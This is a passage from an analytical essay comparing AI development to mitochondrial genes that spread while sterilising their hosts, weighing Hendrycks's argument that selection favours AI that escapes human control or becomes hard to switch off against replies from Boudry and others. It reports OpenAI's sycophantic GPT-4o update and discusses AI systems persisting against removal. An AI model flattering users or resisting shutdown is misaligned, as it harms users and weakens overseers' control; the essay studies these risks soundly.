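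### Design is not natural selection

The mitochondrial rearrangements that create sterility genes are random, whereas engineers change AI systems deliberately and can predict some of the effects. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI development may meet Lewontin's conditions, but argue that it differs greatly from typical natural selection. Digital copying can be nearly error-free, improvements often come in large leaps, and people choose among them. They compare the process to the domestication of animals. Breeders can compete fiercely and still produce docile animals if buyers want docility.

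Hendrycks anticipates this objection. Companies under pressure from rivals often choose what keeps them competitive over what is safest, so their choices can have much the same effect as natural selection. In a passage Boudry quotes, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels add that selection continues after a company releases a model. The company may select for docility, but online platforms may then select for engagement, and attackers may select for the ability to do damage.

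Boudry replies that AI systems are less likely to all evolve towards dominance when many selectors have different aims, much as breeders have produced many kinds of dog. The harm from addictive products such as cigarettes comes from people's pursuit of profit, not blind evolution.

This is a good reason to doubt that market competition by itself will produce AI systems that seek power. But people also designed cigarettes, and the designs that spread were those that sold well, even though they damaged smokers' health. Deliberate design makes the more extreme predictions less likely, but a designed product can still succeed without being good for its users.

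### Transmission, preferences and welfare

The term "evolutionary interest" refers to transmission, not to preferences or welfare, so it can apply to a system that spreads widely without wanting to. Hendrycks uses "selfish" in the same way.

How an AI spreads does not determine whether it is good for people. If a personal AI were passed on through exactly the same children as its user's genes, there would be no conflict of the mitochondrial kind, but the AI could still make the whole family miserable, as long as the misery didn't reduce the number of children. Conversely, an assistant might spread because it was cheap to run, which could be harmless to its users or even good for them.

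We also can't use the comparison to predict whether AI systems will have goals that conflict with ours, because mitochondrial genes have no goals. Training might produce such goals even in a system that nobody copied, and a widely copied system might not have them.

### Copying from user to user

mtDNA normally reaches a new animal only through its mother, so a variant that stops females from reproducing can't persist for long. AI systems can also spread sideways, from one user to another. This weakens the link between a system's success and the welfare of any particular user, because new users can replace those it harms or drives away.

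Boudry and Friederich draw a more reassuring conclusion from sideways copying. They argue that when developers borrow improvements from one another, lines of descent mix, and natural selection is less able to build up adaptations within a single line. They may be right, but this offers little protection against a harmful feature that is already popular, since developers can borrow that too.

Repairs can also be made directly to AI systems already in use, which is an advantage over mitochondria. A restorer gene has to pass from parent to offspring, so it takes many generations to spread even when selection strongly favours it. OpenAI finished releasing the sycophantic update on a Friday and changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

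### Choosing the rule in time

People can decide how an AI system will spread before they release it. They could require a family's system to pass from either parent at random, or let evidence of harm block an update even if users like it. This ability to plan ahead is probably the strongest reason to expect a better outcome than in mitochondria, since natural selection can't favour a nuclear restorer gene for its ability to counter a mitochondrial sterility gene that doesn't exist yet.

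OpenAI made a change of this kind, but only after the sycophantic update had gone wrong. It committed to treating problems such as deception and unreliability as possible reasons to block a release, even if user trials look good. However, OpenAI itself decides how to apply this rule. The states in the Character.AI case also acted late, setting their conditions when the company had already collected the chats and was selling its assets.

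Restorers arose in large populations over many generations. Different plants carried different genetic variants, and most variants could fail to restore pollen without preventing another from succeeding. Human institutions don't have to wait for a lucky mutation, but they can't test thousands of laws or safety rules at once. They may also have much less time. Hendrycks suggests AI systems could eventually go through several generations in minutes.

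The quick response to the GPT-4o update may also be a poor guide to other cases, because the update's flattery was conspicuous, while a gradual loss of users' skills could take years to detect. If a sterility gene wipes out one population of plants, others may survive elsewhere, but an assistant that most people use would leave few populations unaffected.

### Who controls the copying

The nuclear genome has some control over mtDNA because it encodes the machinery that copies mtDNA. Who or what would have similar control over AI is an open question.

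At present, a company that keeps a model on its own servers can decide whether to copy, change or delete it. Developers of open-weight models publish the parameters, so anyone with suitable computers can copy and modify them. Hendrycks warns that people would lose influence over later systems if AI systems took over developing their successors.

But even firm human control may not protect users. A conflict between mitochondrial and nuclear genes has two sides, while an AI assistant involves at least a user, a company and a model. If the company controls how the model is copied, it resembles the nucleus more than the user does. OpenAI had full control of GPT-4o when it released the sycophantic version. Keeping AI under human control reduces the risk that it will copy itself without limit, but users also need some influence over the people who control it.

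### Would selection break up a partnership?

Hendrycks argues that selection would tend to undermine a symbiosis between humans and AI. Partners in nature often stay together because each provides something the other needs. Corals, for example, shelter algae that pass on up to 90% of the organic material they make by photosynthesis. If AI systems could eventually do everything more efficiently without people, a human partner would be a burden, and systems that worked alone would spread faster than those that didn't. People could design AI systems to need human wellbeing in order to function, but Hendrycks expects selection to find ways around such a requirement.

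Hendrycks also points out that a system built into daily operations is harder to switch off and so more likely to persist. This is a problem for the merger argument, which treats mutual dependence as a reason to expect shared interests. People's dependence on an AI system could increase simply because it protects the system from removal.

Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026), in *Position*, take a very different approach, treating a person and an AI system as a single coupled cognitive system. They argue that safety must come from designing the whole system so that each part regulates the other, because outside constraints on the AI alone won't be enough. People would set goals and make value judgements, while the AI would find patterns and explore alternatives. They see careless delegation as the main danger, in which people lose skills or accept the AI's conclusions without thinking.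 To prevent this, they suggest requiring AI systems to justify their conclusions, indicate uncertainty and draw on a range of sources.

This suggests one reply to Hendrycks. If people continue to contribute judgement that AI systems lack, they are not a burden, and selection need not favour systems that work without them. That reply becomes weaker if AI systems come to exceed human judgement too. Boudry's reply is that greater ability doesn't by itself create a drive to escape control. Chess programs far surpass the best human players and are no harder to control than before. But a chess program can only choose moves in a game, so its behaviour is weak evidence of what a capable agent with access to money or computers would do.

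Regulation within the pair also leaves out the pressures that decide which pairs survive. Gutoreva and colleagues suggest measuring how tightly a person and an AI system are coupled by how much information their decisions share over time. They propose this as a measure of coupling, not safety, and the two must remain separate because a sycophantic assistant that echoed its user would score highly.

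*The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) describes two further pressures from outside the pair. Companies can design products that exploit people's habits, as makers of junk food and social media do, and they have far more resources for planning than any individual user. Users can also harm one another without meaning to. Each may save time by delegating work to AI without checking it, but if everyone does this, it lowers the standards of knowledge they all rely on. Hila models this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which the choices that are best for each individual leave everyone worse off. Hila proposes better communication and institutional standards as a remedy, which no single user can provide.

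Hendrycks's prediction depends on people having little left to offer and AI systems being able to escape the rules people impose, and neither is certain. Even if neither condition holds, a well-regulated partnership could fail because of competition between AI systems. An assistant that asks its user to check sources and think again may be better for that user than one that simply agrees, and still lose customers to it. Good design within the partnership will last only if whoever chooses among AI systems values it enough.

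### A question for any proposed integration

We can't use the mitochondrial comparison to estimate how likely such failures are, because some differences between the two cases make failure more likely, others make it less likely, and nobody knows how much each will matter. But the comparison does suggest a question to ask about any proposed integration: if a change helped the AI system to spread or persist but left its users worse off, what would stop that change?

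For a brain implant, a useful answer would cover who can change the software, how they would find out that a change was harming people, what they would lose by leaving the change in place, and whether the person with the implant could refuse an update and still keep the implant working. It is not enough to answer that people and the system need each other.
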